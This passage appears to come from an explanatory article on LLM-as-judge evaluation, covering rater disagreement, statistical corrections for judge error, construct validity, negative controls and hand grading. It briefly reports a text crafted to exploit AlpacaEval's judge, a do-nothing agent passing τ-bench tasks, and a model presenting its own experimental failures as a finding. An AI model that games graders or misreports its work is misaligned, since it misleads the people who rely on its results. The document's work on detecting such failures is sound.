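Two experts are too few to establish what experts in general prefer, but the study does show that the choice of raters can reverse a result. Tutone and colleagues' raters were volunteers with mixed backgrounds, so their slightly higher ratings for models' stories may also reflect the taste of general readers. That taste would be the right standard for a service that writes bedtime stories, but probably not for a literary magazine.

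### When people disagree with each other

Members of the same group can disagree too. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended prompts: 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers. Having 25 ratings per answer let them distinguish an answer that everyone found mediocre from one that some people loved and others disliked. People often disagreed about which of two answers was better.

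The researchers compared average human ratings with scores from 4 LLM judges, 6 reward models and 56 language models. The language models' scores were based on how predictable each answer was to the model. Scores correlated less strongly with human ratings among answers of similar quality, and among answers that people disagreed about most.

Part of this drop would occur even if a scorer were equally accurate on every answer. Suppose the true quality of a set of answers and a judge's errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71. If a researcher keeps only answers of similar quality, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the judge's errors are the same size. Strong disagreement among raters can also lower the correlation, because an average of 25 divided ratings is less certain than an average of 25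 similar ones. In addition, the smallest group of contested answers contained only 15 of the 750 answers (2%). The lower correlations therefore don't prove that scorers make larger errors on contested answers.

A judge's scores are less informative when the choice is close, and close choices may be common because models often write similar things. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time. Most compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. When two models offer nearly the same metaphor, people's preferences may depend on small details, and a judge's confident verdict may not match what most readers would choose.

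Some disagreement arises because a question has more than one reasonable answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways of collecting ratings: a *forced choice*, in which the rater selects one option, and a *response set*, in which the rater selects every option that seems reasonable.

Suppose ten people must each decide whether a joke is offensive, and seven choose "no" while three choose "yes". All ten might consider both answers reasonable, or seven might firmly reject "yes" while three firmly reject "no". A judge that answers "yes" disagrees with the majority in both cases, but in the first case none of the ten would call its answer wrong. Response sets, which record every answer a person considers reasonable, would distinguish the two cases, so a researcher could penalize a judge only for answers that people reject.

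### What an average agreement leaves out

The full benchmark in Philipp and colleagues' study contains 3,800 questions from a German collection of medical flashcards, each with answers from five models. The physicians rating the answers could mark each one as correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge it confidently. Nine LLM judges received the same instructions.

A majority verdict is easier to match than one colleague's opinion, because individual mistakes partly cancel out. To set a fair standard for the judges, the researchers therefore compared each physician with the majority verdict of the other nine on 200 questions that all ten had rated. The average kappa was 0.709. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the majority verdict of all ten. Comparing this with the average kappa between two physicians, 0.612, would have made the judge look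 better than a physician.

By this measure, Gemini 3 Flash was about as good as a typical physician. But Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges closest to the physicians, never used the option to abstain in 19,000 ratings each, while the median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Kappa did not reflect this difference because the calculation excluded abstentions.

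A hospital or a benchmark's developers can treat an abstention as a sign to get a second opinion, which they never get from a judge that always gives a verdict. But a judge that abstains less often than the physicians isn't necessarily overconfident. Several of the physicians were neurologists, who might well abstain on a question from another field, while a language model's training covers many fields. The two weakest judges abstained the most. Gemma 3 4B, which had the lowest kappa at 0.327, abstained on 5.3% of answers to the easiest questions and 7.5% of answers to the hardest.

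A judge should abstain on the answers it would otherwise get wrong. Philipp and colleagues did not measure whether this happens, and they recommend that future studies do so. A simple test would be to require a verdict on every answer and check whether the judge makes more mistakes on those where it had abstained.

Averages can also hide a judge's errors on individual answers. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models explain in one sentence what a speaker meant in excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the explanations, and people rated a sample of 60. The judge's average scores for each model broadly followed the human averages, but the judge and the human raters often disagreed on single excerpts, particularly when the meaning was not literal. Han and colleagues suggest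 using such a judge to eliminate weak models, not to replace human raters. Even this use needs more evidence, because people rated only 12 explanations per model.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its scores. Suppose people would label every answer either good or bad. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of good answers that it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of bad answers that it rejects. The share of all answers that it accepts is then

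observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct the results of imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 60% of a model's answers and has a sensitivity of 0.95. If its specificity is 0.70, the true rate is 0.30 / 0.65, or 46%. If its specificity is 0.90, the true rate is 0.50 / 0.85, or 59%.

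A judge may have different error rates for different models. For example, one model's wrong answers might be fluent and well formatted, so the judge rejects only 70% of them, while another's are clumsy and the judge rejects 90%. If the judge accepts 60% of each model's answers overall, the models tie in the ranking, but the second model's true rate of correct answers is 13 points higher.

A judge's errors distort scores even when its error rates are the same for every model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Its raw scores are too high for models whose true rate is below 75% and too low for models above it. It also shrinks a true difference of 10 points between models to 6. The ranking stays the same, apart from random error, but readers would underestimate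 how much better the leading model is.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error, so the formula works badly for judges with a low J, whose scores most need correcting. If J is 0.1, a random error of 1 percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of 10 percentage points in the corrected rate.

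### Intervals from a small human-labeled sample

Researchers have to estimate a judge's error rates from human labels, and an interval around the raw score doesn't include the uncertainty this adds. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, such intervals almost never contained the true rate, except when the true rate was at one of a few values. Intervals that included the uncertainty from 200 human labels contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

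*Prediction-powered inference* also uses a small set of human labels. It measures the difference between the judge's average and the human average on a small sample, then subtracts this difference from the judge's average on all the answers, without calculating the two error rates. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of 5,000 answers, and people label a random sample of 200 of them. The judge accepts 61% of the sample and people accept 52%. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore about 9 points too high, and the corrected estimate for all the answers is 51%.

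The interval depends mainly on how often the judge and the human raters disagree. If they disagree on 30 of the 200 answers, the 95% interval is 51% plus or minus about 5 points. An ordinary interval around the judge's raw score is much narrower, at 60% plus or minus 1.4 points, but it does not include the corrected estimate of 51%. The 200 human labels alone would give 52% plus or minus about 7 points, so including the judge's scores makes the estimate more precise even though their average is wrong.

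A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the estimate relies on the judge:

estimate = human average on sample + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on sample)

In the example, λ = 1 gives 52 + (60 − 61), or 51%. If the judge's verdicts have little relation to the human labels, the method sets λ close to 0, and the result is almost the same as the human average. A poor judge therefore does little harm to the estimate, but people still have to label almost as many answers as they would without it.

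The older formula from medical testing can give a less precise score than human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% for the corrected score to be more precise than an average of the same number of human labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval. When GPT-4.1-mini judged six models on Chatbot Arena, the corrected intervals for their win rates were 18 to 27 points wide, so they could separate only models whose win rates were far apart.

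The two approaches also rely on different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference requires the labeled answers to be typical of the answers that the judge scores. The older formula allows the share of good answers to differ between the two sets, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues consider this an advantage because developers can reuse one labeled set.

### When the judge errs differently on two models

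Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when researchers reuse the same error rates for different models. Two judges evaluated answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with known answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
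|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Older formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Older formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Gemma was the better model, but the raw scores put Qwen well ahead. Using the same error rates for both models made this mistake much larger, and the 95% intervals still excluded the true difference. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so one set of error rates could not be right for both.

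Using separate error rates removed most of the bias, but with Mistral Large the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead, even with twice as many human labels. Three of the four PPI++ intervals were entirely above the true difference. This may be because the labeled questions happened to favor Gemma more than the rest did.

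On mathematics questions, the judges were more accurate, and the true difference between the two models was only 0.3 points. The raw scores still put Qwen ahead by about 4 points, and shared error rates increased this lead to 6 to 9 points. The PPI++ estimates were within about 1 point of zero, and their intervals included the true difference.

Fiedler recommends that researchers label some answers from every model they compare and report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model. If J is low or differs greatly between models, they should make weaker claims instead of looking for the correction with the most favorable result. Researchers then save less by using a judge, because each new model needs its own human labels, at least until there is good evidence that the judge's error rates are similar across models.

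No correction can determine which people should provide the labels. Lee and colleagues assume that raters either agree or resolve their disagreements by a fixed rule. In the short-story study, correcting the judges' scores with the lay raters' labels would have left the models ahead of the human writers, but using the experts' labels would have put the human writers ahead.

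## Checking whether the benchmark measures what it claims

A benchmark can measure the wrong thing even when its judge's verdicts match those of well-chosen raters. If every prompt asks for a riddle, an accurate judge will rank models by how well they write riddles. Calling the result "helpfulness" would be a mistake, and comparing the judge with the raters would not reveal the mistake.

Helpfulness is a *construct*, a quality that researchers want to measure but can't observe directly. *Construct validity* is how well the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of that quality. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of personality and other traits, and AI researchers have since applied it to benchmarks.

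### Evidence that a score measures helpfulness

*Content* evidence concerns coverage. A helpfulness benchmark should contain the kinds of requests users make, in roughly the right proportions. Suppose 60% of users' requests are for help with emails, but only 10% of the benchmark's prompts are. Model A is correctly scored at 8 on emails and 5 on everything else, and model B at 6 and 7. The benchmark puts B well ahead, at 6.9 to 5.3, although A is better for the actual mix of requests, at 6.8 to 6.4.

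The scoring criteria also need to cover what the benchmark claims to measure. Some researchers measure creativity by *n-gram novelty*, which is high when a text contains word sequences that don't occur in a model's training data. But a creative phrase also has to make sense and suit its context. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues collected 7,542 annotations from 26 expert writers who closely read texts by people and models. Novel phrases were more likely to be judged creative, but the writers judged about 9% of the phrases in the top quarter for novelty to be creative. That figure is hard to interpret without the rate for the other phrases. If 4% of all phrases were creative, for example, 9% would be more than double the average. Even so, a benchmark that rewarded novelty alone would mostly reward phrases that the writers did not find creative.

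*Convergent* evidence comes from comparing the score with other measures of the same thing. If a model does well on one helpfulness benchmark, it should tend to do well on another. This evidence is weak when both benchmarks use the same judge, because the judge's biases will make the scores agree. Researchers can check for this by measuring two qualities in two ways, an approach that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske published in 1959. Here are some invented correlations across a set of models:

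| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness rated by judge and helpfulness rated by people | 0.50 |
| Helpfulness rated by judge and creativity rated by judge | 0.90 |
| Helpfulness rated by people and creativity rated by people | 0.40 |

The two helpfulness scores should agree more closely than the judge's scores for two different qualities, but here they agree much less. People see helpfulness and creativity as fairly separate, so the judge is probably rating one overall impression twice, much as scores for different criteria were strongly correlated in Arena-Hard Auto.

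*Discriminant* evidence shows that the score is distinct from things it isn't supposed to measure, such as answer length or general ability. A helpfulness score will still correlate somewhat with ability, since more capable models are usually more helpful. But if it correlated at 0.98 with a multiple-choice knowledge exam, there would be little reason to treat it as a separate measure. A more useful check is to compare models that do equally well on the exam and see whether differences in their helpfulness scores match what users report.

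Finally, *criterion* evidence connects the score to an outcome users care about. For helpfulness, that might be whether people solved their problem or had to ask again. Evaluators need to choose the outcome carefully. Thumbs-up ratings are a real outcome, but they favored the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, and return visits might reflect habit rather than helpfulness.

### What most benchmarks leave out

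*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of this kind of evidence. The team began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini screened out most of the irrelevant ones, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each benchmark, the experts answered a fixed set of questions about what it was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims.

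| What the paper contained | Share of 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The criteria in the first two rows are more lenient than they appear. The reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, such as that of "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. An argument from a benchmark's own authors, for instance that its design better captures users' intentions, could also count as evidence of validity. The third and fifth rows are closer to convergent and criterion evidence, and each applies to only about a third of the benchmarks.

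Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% relied to some extent on whatever data were easy to get. The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well the model calculates with larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was only moderate (0.524, corrected for chance). The survey also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used an LLM judge, while 81.3% used exact matching for at least some answers, so the results describe benchmarks in general better than they describe LLM-judged ones.

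More recent reviews suggest the problems persist. The research group Epoch AI now grades benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) list eight new verdicts in *The Epoch Brief*: one benchmark verified, three flawed, and four with too little published information to judge.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for benchmark designers. Designers should define what they want to measure and test its components separately. They should keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, for example by allowing a retry when a model gets the output format wrong. They should sample prompts that represent the whole task, explain the limits of any data they reuse, and check whether models have already seen the questions in training. They should also use statistics to compare models, study the models' errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it says it does.

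As an example, the reviewers apply the list to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Its creators defined the task clearly, wrote new questions and reported the variation between runs. They also gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic errors wouldn't obscure its reasoning, but they did not make the calculator part of the benchmark, so other teams' scores may not be comparable. Models have since done markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the original problems were in their training data. The reviewers conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of grade-school math, but they are less comfortable treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

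The second recommendation, on unrelated skills, would probably be the hardest to apply to a helpfulness benchmark with an LLM judge. Length, formatting and tone all affect the judge's scores, and a designer can't remove them from an open-ended answer the way a calculator removes the need to do arithmetic on a test.

### Looking for the ability behind the scores

Convergent and discriminant evidence both consist of correlations, so with enough benchmarks and models, researchers can analyze all the correlations at once. The usual tool is a *latent factor model*, which psychologists use for intelligence and personality tests. It assumes that a few unobserved abilities, or *factors*, produce the observed scores:

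score on a benchmark = loading₁ × factor₁ + loading₂ × factor₂ + … + error

Each *loading* measures how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor. The error term covers whatever is specific to one benchmark, such as confusing instructions. In the simplest case, with one factor and standardized scores, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 would give a correlation of 0.56.

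Three helpfulness benchmarks have convergent validity if they all load on one factor. They also have discriminant validity if a geography quiz loads on that factor much less. If the quiz loads just as strongly, the factor is probably general ability, and the data don't justify calling it helpfulness.

Kearns, who co-wrote the 2025 review, applied this method to language models in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025). The study used results for 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a multiple-choice benchmark with tasks from detecting sarcasm to recommending movies. The correlation between pairs of subtasks averaged 0.64. It was 0.93 between two tasks that involve looking up details in a list, but only 0.11 between a task about sports and one about working out who is lying.

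Larger language models do better at nearly everything, so a factor that looks like general ability might only reflect the number of parameters. When Kearns fitted an ordinary five-factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks shared, and it rose with model size. Kearns regards this factor as a stand-in for size, which seems a little strong because size explained only 47% of its variation.

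Kearns's alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, accounts for a language model's size by using it to predict the model's factors. It also transforms the scores to fit an S-shaped curve, since multiple-choice scores start at the level of guessing and flatten out near 100%. With these changes, the single dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

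However, this result seems to come from transforming the scores. A version with transformed scores but no information about size produced almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Even in the full model, the three largest factors were clearly related to size. Adding size improved two statistics that favor simpler explanations of the data, but it made the overall fit slightly worse.

Kearns also tested whether the factors could predict scores on a subtask that was not used to estimate them. The new model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the new model and the existing method was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). One subtask, which asks when a person could have visited a place, accounted for 70% of the average improvement, and the existing method did better on 7 of the 19 subtasks.

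The method is promising, but it has not yet shown that any particular benchmark measures what its name suggests. Applying it to helpfulness would require several helpfulness benchmarks, many models and more than one kind of scorer. The BIG-Bench Hard subtasks did not need a judge, but if one judge scored all the helpfulness benchmarks, its preferences could produce a factor that the analysis could not distinguish from helpfulness.

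### Relevant answers and better answers

A metric may pass one validity test and still be useless for ranking models. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RECOM* using opinion questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit. They collected 15,000 questions from September 2025 and had five small open models, with 7 to 10 billion parameters, answer each in under 50 words. They dropped every question that any model declined to answer, which left 11,528. They then used several automatic metrics to compare each answer with the replies people had posted.

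As a baseline, the team shuffled the answers so that each question got an answer to a different question. Shuffling keeps the answers' lengths and style the same and removes only their connection to the question. The team calls a metric valid if it separates the matched answers from the shuffled ones. This is much narrower than construct validity, because an answer can be relevant and still be bad.

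*Cosine similarity*, which compares the overall meaning of two texts, separated matched from shuffled answers very well, with a Cohen's *d* of about 2. But it hardly distinguished between the five models, with no difference above 0.1. *BERTScore precision*, which tries to match each word of the answer to a counterpart in the reply, was worse at separating matched from shuffled answers, with a *d* of about 0.8, but showed differences of up to 0.63 between models.

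Most of those differences came from length. Qwen2.5-7B's answers averaged 12 words and Llama 3.1 8B's averaged 33, and BERTScore precision ranked the models almost exactly from shortest answers to longest. It's easier for every word in an answer to have a counterpart when the answer is short. Once the team adjusted for length, the largest difference between two models fell from 0.63 to 0.09. A difference of 0.34 remained with a third metric, MoverScore, but that metric was only moderately good at detecting shuffled answers.

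Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that there is a tradeoff between the two jobs and attribute it to how the metrics represent text. They acknowledge but can't rule out a simpler explanation, that the five models were about equally good. Three LLM judges also found only small differences between the models. Without an independent ranking of the models, nobody can tell whether cosine similarity missed real differences or correctly found none. The length adjustment has a similar weakness, because if Qwen's short answers really were better, it would have removed some of Qwen's deserved lead.

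Even so, high scores for relevant answers don't show that a metric can pick the better of two relevant answers, which is what a ranking requires. Landesberg's experiment with deliberately unhelpful answers supports the same conclusion about LLM judges.

### Answers that should score near the bottom

Shuffled answers are a *negative control*, an input that should get a very low score if the benchmark works. Two others are an empty answer and the same text given for every prompt. Testing them takes little effort because no person has to rate the answers.

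Each control detects a different fault. An empty answer that earns points suggests an error in the program around the scorer, such as a default score for missing text. A constant answer tests whether the score depends on the prompt. Shuffled answers, each paired with another answer's prompt, are the hardest for a scorer to detect because they are fluent, well formatted and of normal length. A judge that scored only those features would give shuffled and matched answers the same average.

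The three judges in *RECOM* passed this test. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave matched answers an average of 4.1 to 4.6 for relevance and shuffled answers about 1.2. The control was also useful for older metrics such as BERTScore, whose main score was between 85% and 87% for all five models, only slightly above the 84% for shuffled answers. A benchmark that publishes such scores should also publish the shuffled score beside them.

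The right floor for shuffled answers depends on the type of score. In pairwise scoring, a shuffled answer should lose nearly every comparison with a real one. A reward model's scores for shuffled answers can be interpreted only by comparing them with its scores for real answers to the same prompts.

Negative controls would be especially informative for a utility score like NoveltyBench's. Ten shuffled answers would almost certainly count as ten different ones and get full credit for novelty, so only the reward model's grades could keep the score down. If those grades averaged 3 out of 10, the irrelevant answers would have a utility of about 3.0, higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 2.36.

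Widely used benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, have failed such tests. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a text, written to exploit the judge, that achieved top-ranked win rates when submitted as the response to every question, although it answered none of them. Adjusting for length did not prevent this. An ordinary constant answer, such as a polite greeting, would not have ranked as high, so a benchmark can pass the simple version of this test and still be open to manipulation.

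Benchmarks for agents have a similar problem when the correct outcome is to change nothing. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, some customers ask for things that the policy forbids. The scorer checks the final state of the booking database, which an agent that does nothing leaves correct for these requests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. A scorer could avoid this by also requiring the agent to tell the customer why the request isn't possible.

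Passing all these controls shows that the score depends on the answer's connection to the prompt, but it provides little evidence about whether the benchmark can distinguish a good answer from a mediocre one.

### Comparing scores with hand grading

To check whether a benchmark measures what it claims, someone has to grade good and mediocre answers by hand and compare those grades with the benchmark's scores. Epoch AI has done this with its own work. It runs the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, and also tests whether models can do its employees' jobs. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt per task without help.

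Epoch graded the results against the criteria it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of these criteria on average. They scored 166 and 169 on the index.

In November, Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two then leading its index, on its work tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for employees. The index ranks models against each other, so a model can lead it and still fall short of what an employer needs.

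With only 11 tasks, hand grading can't detect small differences between models. Suppose one model scored 17 points higher than another on average, and the gap had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. The 95% interval for the average gap would be about plus or minus 17 points, so even that gap could just about be due to chance. The tie at 65% in October therefore doesn't show that the two leaders were equally good.

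Two examples from October show faults that are obvious to an experienced reader but hard to capture in the easily graded tasks most benchmarks use. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it allowed the tested models too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. After studying many examples of Epoch's graphics, Fable 5.1 made a crowded chart where a human designer had made a simple one. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

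Hand-graded percentages are also hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues point out that a model that meets 65% of the criteria hasn't necessarily done 65% of the job, because the criteria it meets may be the easy ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those results if an employee had submitted it.

Coding benchmarks usually count a solution as correct if it passes the program's tests. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The agent's solutions passed the tests in 38% of cases, but none was ready to use as it stood. Common problems were missing documentation, too few tests of the new code, and poor code quality.

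In 2026, METR published a larger comparison, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. METR asked maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review agents' solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests.

Maintainers can be too strict or inconsistent, so METR also had them review human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68% of these, so METR used 68% instead of 100% as the standard for the models. If maintainers approve 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The estimate that maintainers would reject half of the passing solutions already includes this correction. The estimate may still be somewhat harsh on the agents, because they had no chance to respond to a reviewer's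 comments as a human developer would.

The automatic tests are still useful because they correctly measure whether code does what the tests check. But a score of 60% does not mean that a project could accept 60% of the solutions.

### Is reading too slow and subjective?

Hand grading takes far more time than running a script, readers disagree, and a reader who already knows the scores can easily find reasons why they are right or wrong. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, an Epoch AI researcher nevertheless argues that the field needs much more subjective evaluation of realistic tasks, because benchmarks all seem to run into the same bottlenecks.

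Finding a serious fault takes less time than it seems, because it doesn't require reading many answers. If 10% of a model's answers have a fault, a random sample of 30 will include at least one of them 96% of the time. However, a sample that small gives only a rough estimate of how common the fault is. If none of the 30 answers has it, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

To limit hindsight, readers should grade *blind*, without knowing which model wrote an answer or what score it received. Someone else removes the names, shuffles the answers and keeps the key until all the grades are in. Readers may still recognize a model's style. In the short-story study, for example, the experts could usually tell when a model had written a story. Converting all answers to plain text would remove one clue, but also formatting that some users find helpful.

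A team can measure how subjective the grades are by having several readers grade the same answers. If two careful readers agree no better than chance, as measured by Cohen's kappa, the disagreement between the team and its benchmark may have no right answer. Reporting that opinions differ would then be more honest than letting one person's taste overrule the score.

The team should also write down its criteria before anyone reads the answers. Epoch could do this easily because it already had standards for its employees. But reading often reveals faults that nobody expected, which fixed criteria can miss. One solution is to read in two rounds. In the first, readers note whatever seems wrong. The team turns these notes into criteria, and readers apply them to a fresh set of answers. Only the second round counts as evidence of how common a fault is.

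A small blind comparison can detect a strong preference between two models' answers but not a slight one. If readers had no preference overall, 20 pairs would produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 about 4% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 12 to 8 about 50% of the time.

### What to do when scores and impressions disagree

Suppose a team's benchmark ranks a new model first, but its users find the model worse than the old one. The checks below start with those that take the least work and those that catch faults that would distort all the later checks.

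1. Write down what the score is supposed to mean and for whom, and what exactly seems wrong. "The new model repeats itself in long answers" is testable, while "the new model feels worse" is not yet.

2. Look at the raw records for a few dozen prompts. Check that the answers are complete, that the judge received the right prompt and answer, and that the program extracted the score correctly. Missing verdicts that count as ties or zeros are easy to fix.

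3. Submit empty, constant and shuffled answers. If any of them scores well above the floor, repair the scorer before going further.

4. Repeat the judging, with the answers in both orders if it is pairwise, and calculate an interval for the gap between the models by resampling the prompts. If the interval includes zero, the benchmark has not ranked one model above the other, and there may be nothing to explain.

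5. Have at least two people grade a random sample of both models' answers blind. Add some of the highest- and lowest-scored answers, but keep them out of the average. If the readers' preferences match the benchmark's ranking, the original impression may have come from a few memorable answers, or from prompts that the benchmark lacks. In that case, go to step 8.

6. Where the readers and the scorer disagree, decide for each answer whether the cause is an unclear question, a wrong reference answer, an incomplete rubric or the scorer's own preference.

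7. Test the suspected cause by changing only that. If the scorer seems to reward length, pad some answers without adding information and score them again. If a reference is wrong, correct it and rescore every model, including those that benefited from the error.

8. Compare the benchmark's prompts with what users actually ask. Sort both into types, and recalculate the models' averages with the users' proportions. If the users' complaints concern long conversations and the benchmark has only single questions, no reweighting will help, and the team needs new prompts.

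9. Check the revised score against an outcome that played no part in the revision, such as how often users have to ask again. Use fresh prompts, because a benchmark that the team has adjusted until it matches its own impressions will naturally agree with them.

10. If the disagreement remains, publish both results and narrow the claim. A score that predicts which answer people prefer at first glance can be useful under that name, even if it turns out to be a poor measure of helpfulness.
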